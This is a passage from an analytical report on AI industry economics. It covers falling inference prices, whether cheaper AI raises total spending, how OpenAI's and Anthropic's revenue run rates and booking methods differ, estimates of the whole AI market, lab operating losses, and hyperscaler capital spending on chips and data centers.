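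The third cause is distillation, in which a lab has a large model produce many worked answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model needs less arithmetic and memory per token than the large one. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training six small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model R1.

Zhu's data suggest that small models contribute much of the price decline. In May 2025, when the index had one of its three largest monthly falls, GPT-4.1 nano accounted for about 66% of the fall and GPT-4.1 mini for another 33%. In September, when the index fell the most, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini together accounted for about 64%. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained these models to show how much of their contribution came from distillation rather than better data or design. Artificial Analysis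 also credits part of the progress in 2025 to large models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

*The Price of Progress* offers the best evidence on how these causes compare. It examines open-weight models because many companies can serve them, so competition should already keep prices close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about threefold each year. On a logarithmic scale, that would be half to two thirds of the total annual fall of 5-fold to 10-fold, with hardware and competition making up the rest.

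Competition has clearly played some part. The price of each new level of performance falls quickly at first, which is consistent with rivals competing away an initial premium. Artificial Analysis says more intense competition helped cut the cost of every level of capability in 2025. But labs mostly compete by releasing better models and seldom cut the prices of old ones. Anthropic's 67% price cut for its top line of models, for example, came with a new model, Opus 4.5. Open-weight models add pressure because anyone with enough chips can offer them without having to recover the cost of training.

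These causes have different effects on profit. If a lab charges $1 for a task that costs 40 cents to serve, its margin is 60%. If better chips and software halve the cost to 20 cents and the lab halves its price to 50 cents, the margin is still 60%, but the lab earns 30 cents per task instead of 60 and has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. If competition halves the price and the cost stays at 40 cents, the margin drops to 20%. Price cuts from competition must also stop near the cost of serving, while those from technical improvements can continue for longer.

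Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading labs less than people think, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That is a good reason to expect the labs to keep their customers, but their profits are less certain, because a lab that matches the price of an open-weight model earns little on each sale. The labs therefore need customers who will pay extra for the newest level of performance.

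### Whether lower prices raise total spending

Many people in the industry expect cheaper AI to increase total spending. CatalystNeuro and Huxiu both cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Fortune (2026) describes the data center boom as based on a similar premise, that demand for AI computing is close to infinite and businesses will therefore either pay more for smarter models or use vastly more of them.

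The argument's first premise is that the price of a given piece of work is falling. The evidence above supports this, though the rate is uncertain. The second premise, also plausible, is that many tasks not worth doing at today's price would be worth doing at a lower one. For example, a company might have an agent read every contract it has signed if reading them all cost $100, but only the largest if it cost $10,000.

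The next premise is much stronger. The amount of work has to grow by a larger factor than the price falls, or total spending will shrink. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, quantity is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price, and spending is proportional to P^(1−ε). Spending therefore rises after a price cut only if ε is above 1. After a 12.7-fold fall in price, the results are:

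| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as much | 28% of the old level |
| 1 | 12.7 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 45 times as much | 3.6 times the old level |

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies spend $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times the previous year's market. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic and benefits from high estimates. If the price fell 12.7-fold and nothing else changed, fourfold spending would imply about 51 times the quantity and an elasticity of 1.55. If customers' prices fell by 48%, as OpenRouter's might over a full year, fourfold spending would imply only about 7.7 times the quantity but an elasticity of about 3.1.

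Neither number is a real estimate of elasticity, because much besides price changed. Models began to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, and more companies tried them. Both changes would have raised spending even without price cuts. To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need to see how customers react when the price changes but the model does not, which Zhu's data show is rare.

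The Jevons argument also assumes that AI makes up a large part of a task's cost. Suppose a company pays $1 for an agent's work and $10 for an employee to check it. A 92% fall in the price of AI would cut the total from $11 to $10.08, or about 8%. Even a company very sensitive to the total cost would have little reason to delegate more. Huxiu similarly argues that cheap intelligence is not the same as cheap labor, because checking and trust become the bottleneck. The Jevons argument is therefore strongest where software can check the result, as in much of programming, and weaker in fields such as law.

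Customers also report rationing their use. In an October 2026 survey by the software company Cloudera, 89% of organizations said they had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs. Cloudera sells software for managing data and running AI, including on a company's own servers, so it gains when businesses worry about paying outside labs by the token. The 89% also combines two different responses. A company that cancels a project will buy fewer tokens, but one that redesigns it to use caching or a cheaper model may do just as much work with AI as it planned.

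McKinsey (2026) found a much smaller problem. About 20% of respondents to its survey said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI, and most planned to invest more. Both results could be true if many companies changed their plans to save money but kept using AI. McKinsey is a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, so it has its own reasons to report enthusiasm, but its survey question is more relevant here.

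Customers who cut back because of the price may buy more again when it falls, so rationing is consistent with the Jevons argument. But many companies ration by setting a fixed budget, and a customer who always spends the same amount has an elasticity of 1. When the price halves, this customer buys twice as many tokens and the seller receives no more money. Total revenue then grows only through new customers or larger budgets.

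Companies in ICONIQ's survey expected their spending on AI for internal productivity to rise from 11% of revenue in 2025 to 16% in 2026 and 19% in 2027. Shares that large cannot keep rising for long unless the spending pays for itself. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

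## What the revenue figures measure

Token counts and prices don't show how much customers actually pay, so the labs' revenue matters a great deal to Benaich's argument. You and Bye put the two labs' combined revenue run rate at $105 billion in August, up from about $30 billion at the start of 2026. OpenAI accounts for over $40 billion of the August figure and Anthropic for $65 billion. At the time, the Anthropic number came from a press report, which Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) credits to Bloomberg.

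The two labs' combined run rate had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. You and Bye combine the labs because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI and then overtaking it. Even so, they think the 2026 acceleration could be temporary. Coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and a jump like that may happen only once. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024.

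### What a run rate is

A company calculates its run rate by multiplying a month's revenue by 12 or a quarter's by 4. A lab that takes in $5 billion in August has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it took in only $1 billion in January. No accounting rule defines the term. Companies usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes use recent bookings (orders that customers have signed), according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

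For a company that grows quickly, the run rate is much higher than the revenue it has earned. Suppose the labs' combined run rate grew at a steady exponential pace from $30 billion to $105 billion over eight months. After t months it would be

R(t) = 30 × 3.5^(t/8) billion dollars,

which is growth of about 17% a month. The labs earn a twelfth of the run rate each month, so their revenue over the eight months is

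(1/12) × ∫₀⁸ R(t) dt = (8/12) × (105 − 30) ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 39.9.

Revenue for the first eight months of 2026 is about $40 billion, well under half of the $105 billion annual run rate. If the run rate then stopped growing, the last four months would add $35 billion, for a total of $75 billion in 2026.

A run rate is also a poor measure of how much customers have promised to buy. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Customers who pay by the token can usually stop when they like. At the end of September, Anthropic's contracts guaranteed it $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace.

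So far, most of these customers have greatly increased their spending. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. But its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and Sacra points out that big buyers can switch models.

### What happened after August

Better evidence on Anthropic came in the autumn, when the company prepared to sell shares to the public and so had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the amended filing gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier.

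Four times the third-quarter figure is $67.8 billion, so the $65 billion reported for the end of July was about right. The two figures also suggest that growth had slowed by then. If July's revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, or $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each. July's revenue may have been lower if the $65 billion was based on the last days of the month. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts quarterly growth at 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which explains only a small part of the slowdown.

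Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. This is hard to reconcile with the filing unless sales picked up sharply that month. Anthropic left its own October figure blank in the amendment.

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by September. It was still about that at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't name its source for this, so the plateau is less certain than the revenue figures Anthropic filed.

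Adding $50 billion to Sacra's $80 billion gives about $130 billion for late October. At the earlier pace of 17% a month, the total would have been about $144 billion. So the labs are still growing very fast, but Benaich's $105 billion figure dates from near the end of a period of unusually fast growth.

These quarterly results also provide a check on the worked example. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion and OpenAI's was about $12.4 billion. Adding a little under two thirds of their third-quarter revenue brings the eight-month total to about $46 billion. This is more than the example's $40 billion because the labs grew fastest early in the year, but it is still less than half of the run rate.

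### Gross and net sales

OpenAI and Anthropic also count their sales differently. Businesses often buy a lab's models through a cloud company, which takes a share of the price. If the lab counts as the seller, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost (gross booking). If the cloud company counts as the seller, the lab records only what it receives (net booking). An accounting professor cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

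When a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic can record $100. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that OpenAI counts roughly 20 cents of each partner dollar, so OpenAI would record about $20 on some of its partner sales. If both labs make a $20 profit, gross booking shows $100 of revenue, $80 of costs and a 20% margin, while net booking shows $20 of revenue and a 100% margin. The lab that books gross looks five times as large, though the profit is the same.

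This difference caused some embarrassment in October. OpenAI had indicated to investors that its run rate for September was $70 billion, and a month later The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reported that it was $50 billion. Mills explains that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The $50 billion followed OpenAI's own method. If OpenAI keeps 20% of sales through partners, the $20 billion gap implies $25 billion a year in such sales, of which it books $5 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the shares vary between deals.

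Epoch AI's $105 billion therefore probably mixes the two methods. OpenAI's share, over $40 billion, is about four times the $10 billion it booked for the third quarter, so it must be close to a net figure, while Anthropic's $65 billion is gross. If September's gross-to-net ratio of 70 to 50 also held in August, OpenAI's $40 billion becomes $56 billion and the total becomes $121 billion. The same adjustment raises January's total from $30 billion to about $38 billion. Growth from January to August would then be about 3.2-fold instead of 3.5-fold, because the adjustment gives more weight to OpenAI, which grew more slowly than Anthropic.

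Counting Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method would instead reduce the total. The size of the reduction depends on how much Anthropic sells through cloud providers and what share of those sales they keep. The difference in method can change the combined figure by tens of billions of dollars, but it can't account for growth of this size.

### Counting the same dollar more than once

In the Cursor example, three companies reported a total of $190 in revenue from one programmer's $100. One way to avoid counting the same money more than once is to include only what the final customer pays. Another is to add up what each company keeps after paying its suppliers, which is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud company. Both methods give $100.

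Adding OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's causes little double counting, because neither sells much to the other. Double counting becomes a serious problem when analysts measure the whole industry. Dubach added up the AI revenue of 68 companies, at annual rates from late 2025 and early 2026, and got about $386 billion. Removing the chip makers, which mostly sell to other companies on the list, left $131 billion. Adjusting for resale between clouds, labs and server makers reduced the total to about $123 billion, less than a third of the original sum.

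According to Dubach, CoreWeave got 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the computing power to its own customers. A payment for AI on Microsoft's cloud could therefore count as revenue for both companies. CoreWeave also buys Nvidia's chips ahead of demand, so Nvidia's revenue partly measures what companies expect to sell, and it doesn't belong in a total of what customers spend on AI today.

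### Estimates of the whole market

Estimates of total AI revenue range from tens of billions of dollars to well over a trillion, mostly because they include different things.

In June 2026 Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated that generative AI had brought in $110 billion over twelve months, after removing double counting, and had reached a run rate of $175 billion. The two figures are consistent if revenue grew steadily by a factor of about 2.75 over the year. Reporting the $175 billion as "annual revenue" would overstate what customers had paid by 59%.

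Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, measures a narrower market and gets about the same number. Its figure for September 2026 is $177 billion, 5.4 times the $33 billion of a year earlier. (The "more than four times" in its summary refers to the increase of over $140 billion.) Menlo Ventures originally put 2025 at $37 billion. The new figure is probably lower because it excludes the $4 billion for model-training infrastructure that Dubach lists in a breakdown of the original estimate.

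The $177 billion estimate must be closer to a run rate than to what companies paid over the past twelve months. Menlo Ventures attributes 69% of it, or $122 billion, to the leading labs, but OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $56 billion from all their customers in the first nine months of 2026, and far less per month before that. The estimate looks high even as a run rate. In September, the two companies' combined run rate was about $118 billion with OpenAI's sales booked net, or $138 billion with both companies' sales booked gross, and both totals include individuals' payments for ChatGPT.

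Dubach compared four estimates for 2025 that differ by up to a factor of 40. The smallest was Menlo Ventures' $37 billion, from a survey of 495 AI decision-makers at US companies. Dubach's own sum of suppliers' revenue was $100 billion to $135 billion, depending on how much resale is removed. IDC, a market research firm, estimated $307 billion because it also included consulting, installation and some hardware. Gartner, another research firm, forecast $1.478 trillion by counting the full price of every product with an AI feature. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Generative AI models account for $14.2 billion of Gartner's total, less than 1%.

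Dubach also produced a stricter figure of $63 billion to $73 billion, using only official filings and dollar amounts that executives gave on earnings calls.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 edition | $37 billion | 2025 | US companies' spending on generative AI |
| Dubach, strict version | $63–73 billion | Annual rate, late 2025 to early 2026 | Suppliers' revenue with strong documentation |
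| Dubach, wider version | $100–135 billion | Annual rate, late 2025 to early 2026 | The same, plus private companies' claims and outside estimates |
| Exponential View | $110 billion | Twelve months, published June 2026 | Generative AI revenue without double counting |
| Exponential View | $175 billion | Run rate, June 2026 | The same |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 edition | $177 billion | September 2026, probably a run rate | Companies' spending on deploying generative AI |
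| IDC | $307 billion | 2025 | AI software, services and bundled hardware |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | 2025 | Everything sold with AI in it, including phones |

Dubach adjusts each of the four original estimates to reach the next, but some of the adjustments are rough guesses. For example, to get from the strict figure down to Menlo Ventures' $37 billion, Dubach subtracts $15–20 billion for sales outside the US and $8–12 billion for older kinds of AI. Dubach admits that some of the resulting agreement is coincidental.

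The strict figure is also out of date. It left out Anthropic's revenue, then about $19 billion a year, because the only source was a remark by Anthropic's chief executive. The company has since filed accounts with the SEC, the best kind of evidence in Dubach's ranking, and its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. That is more than the lower end of Dubach's strict estimate for the whole industry. Some of it overlaps with sales that Amazon and Google already report, but the well-documented part of AI revenue has grown a lot since May.

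Exponential View's figures are the best of these for judging demand for inference, because they cover both consumers and businesses and exclude phones and consulting. The labs' own quarterly revenue is more reliable but covers only part of the market.

### What the labs spend and lose

An operating profit or loss is a company's revenue minus its running costs, including inference, training and staff. It excludes interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's financing. The table compares the labs' 2026 results in billions of dollars.

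| Quarter | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic computing cost | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | 5.7 | −7.0 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | 6.7 | −10.1 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's revenue and third-quarter costs come from its filing, and the other figures in its columns are calculated from Sacra's and Rijo's. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its numbers come from press reports. Augment cites a first-quarter operating margin of about −122%, which implies the loss of $7.0 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives the losses for the second and third quarters. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the third-quarter loss as "adjusted" and calculated from reported margins. Adjusted results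 usually exclude employees' share-based pay, so the full loss is probably larger.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. According to the filing, the third-quarter loss came mainly from two items: $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rented computing is harder to exclude, because Anthropic needed it to serve customers and develop models. Nolan reports that the adjusted margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. The second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

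OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while Anthropic spent $1.03. OpenAI's loss fell from about 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. Its booking method raises that percentage. If it booked revenue gross, the same loss would be about 78% of revenue, using September's ratio of gross to net revenue.

Both labs' finances have improved greatly since 2025. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

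Anthropic's net losses are far larger than its operating losses, but they are a poor measure of how the business is doing. Its net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Much of the $104 billion therefore comes from investors valuing the company more highly. Over the same nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

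The computing bill will keep growing. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Why a lab can profit from inference and still lose money

Inference accounts for most of the direct costs that reduce a lab's gross margin. Training the next model counts as research, so it reduces operating profit but not gross margin. A lab with a healthy gross margin can therefore still make a large loss.

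Neither lab's gross margin is known with much confidence. PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter. It may have been higher, because the filing shows that 52% of revenue remained that quarter after Anthropic had paid for all its computing, including training. In the third quarter, 42% remained. Sacra warns against reading such figures as gross margins, because they subtract the cost of computing for research but leave out other direct costs. Those costs could include the cloud companies' share of sales, which might explain PitchBook's lower estimate.

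An imaginary lab trains one model a year and sells it the year after. Each model brings in three times what it cost to train, and serving it takes up 40% of the revenue, so the gross margin is 60%. For three years, each model costs three times as much to train as the one before. In the fourth year, the lab stops increasing its training budget.

| Year | Revenue | Cost of serving | Cost of training the next model | Operating result |
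|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $9 billion | −$3.6 billion |
| 4 | $27 billion | $10.8 billion | $9 billion | +$7.2 billion |

The model trained in year 1 costs $1 billion to train and earns $1.8 billion after serving costs, so it is profitable. The later models are too. The lab still loses more each year until year 4, because it is always paying to train a model three times as expensive as the one it is selling.

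The argument depends on each model earning back its training cost before a better one replaces it. At a 60% gross margin, a model has to bring in about $1.67 of revenue to cover each dollar of training. Menlo Ventures estimates that the industry now makes $1.70 of revenue for every dollar it spends on developing models, which would be just enough. At PitchBook's 44% margin, $1.70 leaves only 75 cents after serving costs. Menlo Ventures compares this year's revenue with this year's training, most of which is for models that have not yet earned much, so the ratio may understate what each model earns over its life. But its revenue figure also includes the revenue of companies that build on the labs' models, and not all of that money is available to pay for training.

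Labs also can't easily stop training new models. According to You and Bye, revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. That is plausible if every lab stops at once. A lab that stopped alone would probably lose its best-paying customers to rivals within months, so much of what each lab spends on training is a cost of keeping the revenue it already has.

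Anthropic's second-quarter results are the best evidence that revenue from inference can cover the cost of training, since the company paid for both and made a profit. There is no comparable evidence for OpenAI, which also has to pay for inference that earns little or nothing. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra, and many of them use it for free. That month, OpenAI's advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, Landymore reports, or about a dollar per user per year. OpenAI could therefore earn a good margin on each paying customer and still lose money on inference as a whole.

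## What the spending on chips and data centers buys

Benaich puts the 2026 capital spending of four hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, at about $733 billion. That is about seven times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August, although the hyperscalers also build for themselves and for other customers.

### What the $733 billion covers

The spending figure is mostly a forecast. Hyperscalers tell investors how much capex to expect for the year, usually as a range, and revise it as the year goes on. In 2026 they kept raising it. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put the four companies' plans at around $650 billion in February. By the end of April, Fortune (2026) reported that the total could pass $700 billion, and in July Capacity's *The $1tn AI build-out* (2026) put it at roughly $725 billion. Alphabet alone added $15 billion that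 month when it raised its range to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026).

By the end of June, the companies had spent less than half of the $733 billion. Fortune reports that their first-quarter capex was a little over $130 billion. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, puts the second quarter at $181.5 billion, but that includes Oracle. The two quarters total about $310 billion, so to reach $733 billion the four companies would have to spend at least $420 billion, or $210 billion a quarter, in the second half of the year.

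Other totals differ for several reasons. Press reports in July gave $745 billion for 2026, a difference small enough that it could come from how analysts read the companies' guidance. Alphabet's range is $10 billion wide. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Meta's range as $125–145 billion, which is $20 billion wide. Using the top of both ranges instead of the middle adds $15 billion.

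*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), projects more than $800 billion in spending, partly because it includes Oracle. Early in the year Oracle was aiming to spend $50 billion, according to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026*. Adding that to Benaich's total gives only $783 billion, so the rest of the difference must come from higher spending guidance or a different way of counting.

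Sources disagree even about past spending. For 2025, Axios reports $359 billion for the four companies and Fortune about $410 billion. The most likely explanation is that some analysts include leased equipment and others don't. A total of $733 billion would be a 104% increase on the lower figure but a 79% increase on the higher one.

Some of the money is not for AI. Futurum notes that most, but not all, of Amazon's planned $200 billion is for data centers, and hyperscalers are also adding ordinary cloud computers. AInauten's *The data center era that's reshaping America* reports that about three quarters of the capex of five hyperscalers is for AI. If that share holds for the four hyperscalers Benaich covers, they are investing about $550 billion in AI.

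Global estimates differ even more. IDC (2026) forecasts $497 billion for AI infrastructure, counting computing equipment but not buildings. Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* reports a forecast of over $1 trillion for data centers of all kinds.

| Estimate for 2026 | Amount | Whose spending | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | $497 billion | All buyers worldwide | AI computing equipment |
| Benaich | $733 billion | Four US hyperscalers | All capex |
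| AInauten | Over $750 billion | The same four and Oracle | All capex |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Over $800 billion | The same four and Oracle | All capex |
| Converge Digest | Over $1 trillion | All operators worldwide | All data centers |

Capacity also reports a total of over $1 trillion, but that figure combines the four companies' budgets for 2026 with the $500 billion planned over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. The total is therefore not one year's spending.

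### What a gigawatt costs

The size of a data center is usually given as the electrical power it can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, based on the costs of a 200-megawatt campus. The smaller campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 US homes.

Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the 200 megawatts, which leaves 167 megawatts for the computers. A rack, or cabinet, of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks, or 84,000 chips.

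| Part of the cost | 200 megawatts | One gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Building and its systems | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

The racks cost about $4 million each, or $4.7 billion of the $5.6 billion for equipment. The whole campus costs nearly $100,000 per chip.

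Other estimates range from about half of this to somewhat more. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $21–31 million per megawatt including chips and servers, or $21–31 billion per gigawatt. It puts the building alone at $8–14 million per megawatt, with Van Nieuwerburgh's $11 million in the middle of that range. The two estimates therefore differ on the equipment, for which Van Nieuwerburgh allows $28 million per megawatt and Cleary Gottlieb only about $13–17 million. Cleary Gottlieb may have assumed older or less densely packed chips.

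The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. This may be the same estimate as Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt of total power, which is equivalent to $49 billion per gigawatt that reaches the computers.

The four hyperscalers' $550 billion for AI would pay for about 13 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt. The companies won't open that much new data center capacity in 2026, because some of the money goes to sites that will open later and some of the chips go into existing buildings.

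### Where the money goes

Nvidia receives more of this money than any other chip maker. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it ($108 billion) from data centers. Data center revenue was 43% higher than the $75.2 billion reported for a quarter in the first half of the year, which suggests that Nvidia's customers increased their spending as planned.

At that rate Nvidia would sell $431 billion of data center products a year, but much of this comes from customers other than Benaich's four hyperscalers, including smaller cloud companies, governments and AI labs. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center had 550,000 Nvidia chips by late September, according to a post by Elon Musk that the State of AI Report website cites.

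Chen compares Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers with the capex of the five largest. In the June quarter, those sales were $48.7 billion, equal to 26.8% of the five companies' capex, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters earlier. Racks of Nvidia chips make up a larger share, 57%, of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Nvidia's share of capex is lower partly because about a quarter of that capex is not for AI, other suppliers provide some of the parts in a rack, and hyperscalers pay for land and buildings before they buy the chips to fill them.

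Another reason is that hyperscalers design chips of their own, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Amazon's chip business had reached a run rate of $20 billion by the spring, Ehsan reports. Custom chips are even more prominent in the labs' plans. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* adds up the labs' publicly announced agreements for computing power, in gigawatts:

| Lab | Nvidia chips | Other chips | Total |
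|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | About 18.8 | About 28.8 |
| Anthropic | About 1.3 | 12 | About 13.3 |

More than half of OpenAI's non-Nvidia total is a 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom, which will supply chips that OpenAI designs. If the labs carry out these plans, Nvidia's share of spending will probably keep falling.

Memory makers are also doing well, because inference depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory. Micron's quarterly revenue rose 196% in a year to $23 billion, according to BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*. Some of this growth comes from higher prices. According to Converge Digest, the research firm Dell'Oro says memory prices are raising the cost of servers. Meta also cited the cost of components when it raised its guidance. Part of the increase in capex therefore buys no additional computing power. These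 sources don't quantify that part, so growth in capex is best treated as an upper limit on growth in equipment.

### Announced, contracted, built and operating capacity

Companies use gigawatts to describe data centers at different stages. Announced capacity is a public plan. Contracted capacity is capacity a customer has signed an agreement for, often "up to" some amount. Built capacity is in a finished building, with or without chips, and operating capacity is switched on and usable.

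A single project passes through all of these stages. Suppose a developer announces a one-gigawatt campus, signs a lab as the customer for all of it, and finishes half of the buildings. Adding the announced, contracted and built capacity gives 2.5 gigawatts, but the campus will have at most one gigawatt and may not be running any chips yet.

Apart from what suppliers have already delivered, the labs' agreements for 42 gigawatts are all at the contracted stage or earlier. The *Compute Index* says that most of the figures are upper limits, and OpenAI's 10 gigawatts with Nvidia come from a letter of intent. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* counts just over 23 gigawatts of data centers under construction worldwide, for all customers, at the end of September. The labs have several years to take up the capacity in their agreements, but the agreements are a poor guide to how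 much will open soon.

Adding the AI labs' computing capacity to the cloud companies' would count many computers twice, because cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The *Compute Index* avoids this by listing chips under their owner. It also leaves an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio out of OpenAI's total, because no source shows whether the campus is part of the Nvidia agreement or additional to it.

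### Stargate in Abilene

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the company Crusoe builds and owns the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power. The plan is for eight buildings and 450,000 Nvidia chips.

Oracle told investors in September that it had handed over six of the campus's eight buildings to the customer and delivered 131,000 chips there between June and August, according to the State of AI Report. The campus therefore had 75% of its buildings and at least 29% of its planned chips. The chip share is probably higher, because the 131,000 covers only one quarter's deliveries. The index lists all 131,000 as "installing" because a delivered chip may not be running yet, and it gives no figure for how many were operating.

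By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for GB300 racks, 131,000 chips would need about 310 megawatts, and the full 450,000 would need about 1.07 gigawatts and cost around $44 billion. The power figures are approximate because Oracle did not say which chips it had delivered. The first part of the Abilene campus was in use by 2025. KubeDojo cites OpenAI's announcement that the site was running early training and inference work.

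The same campus can therefore appear as a building project for Crusoe, capex for Oracle, contracted capacity for OpenAI and revenue for Nvidia. It isn't included in Benaich's $733 billion, because Oracle isn't one of the four hyperscalers.

Benaich (2025) made the same distinction in *State of AI Report 2025*, where a slide on Stargate's plan for 10 gigawatts was titled "Announced capacity is not operating capacity". The 2026 index applies this distinction more strictly than most news coverage does. For example, it lists one Norwegian site as only announced because nobody had confirmed that service began there as planned in August 2025.

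### What slows construction

In February 2026, the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide that year could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a site started in March 2026 would open in March 2027 at the earliest.

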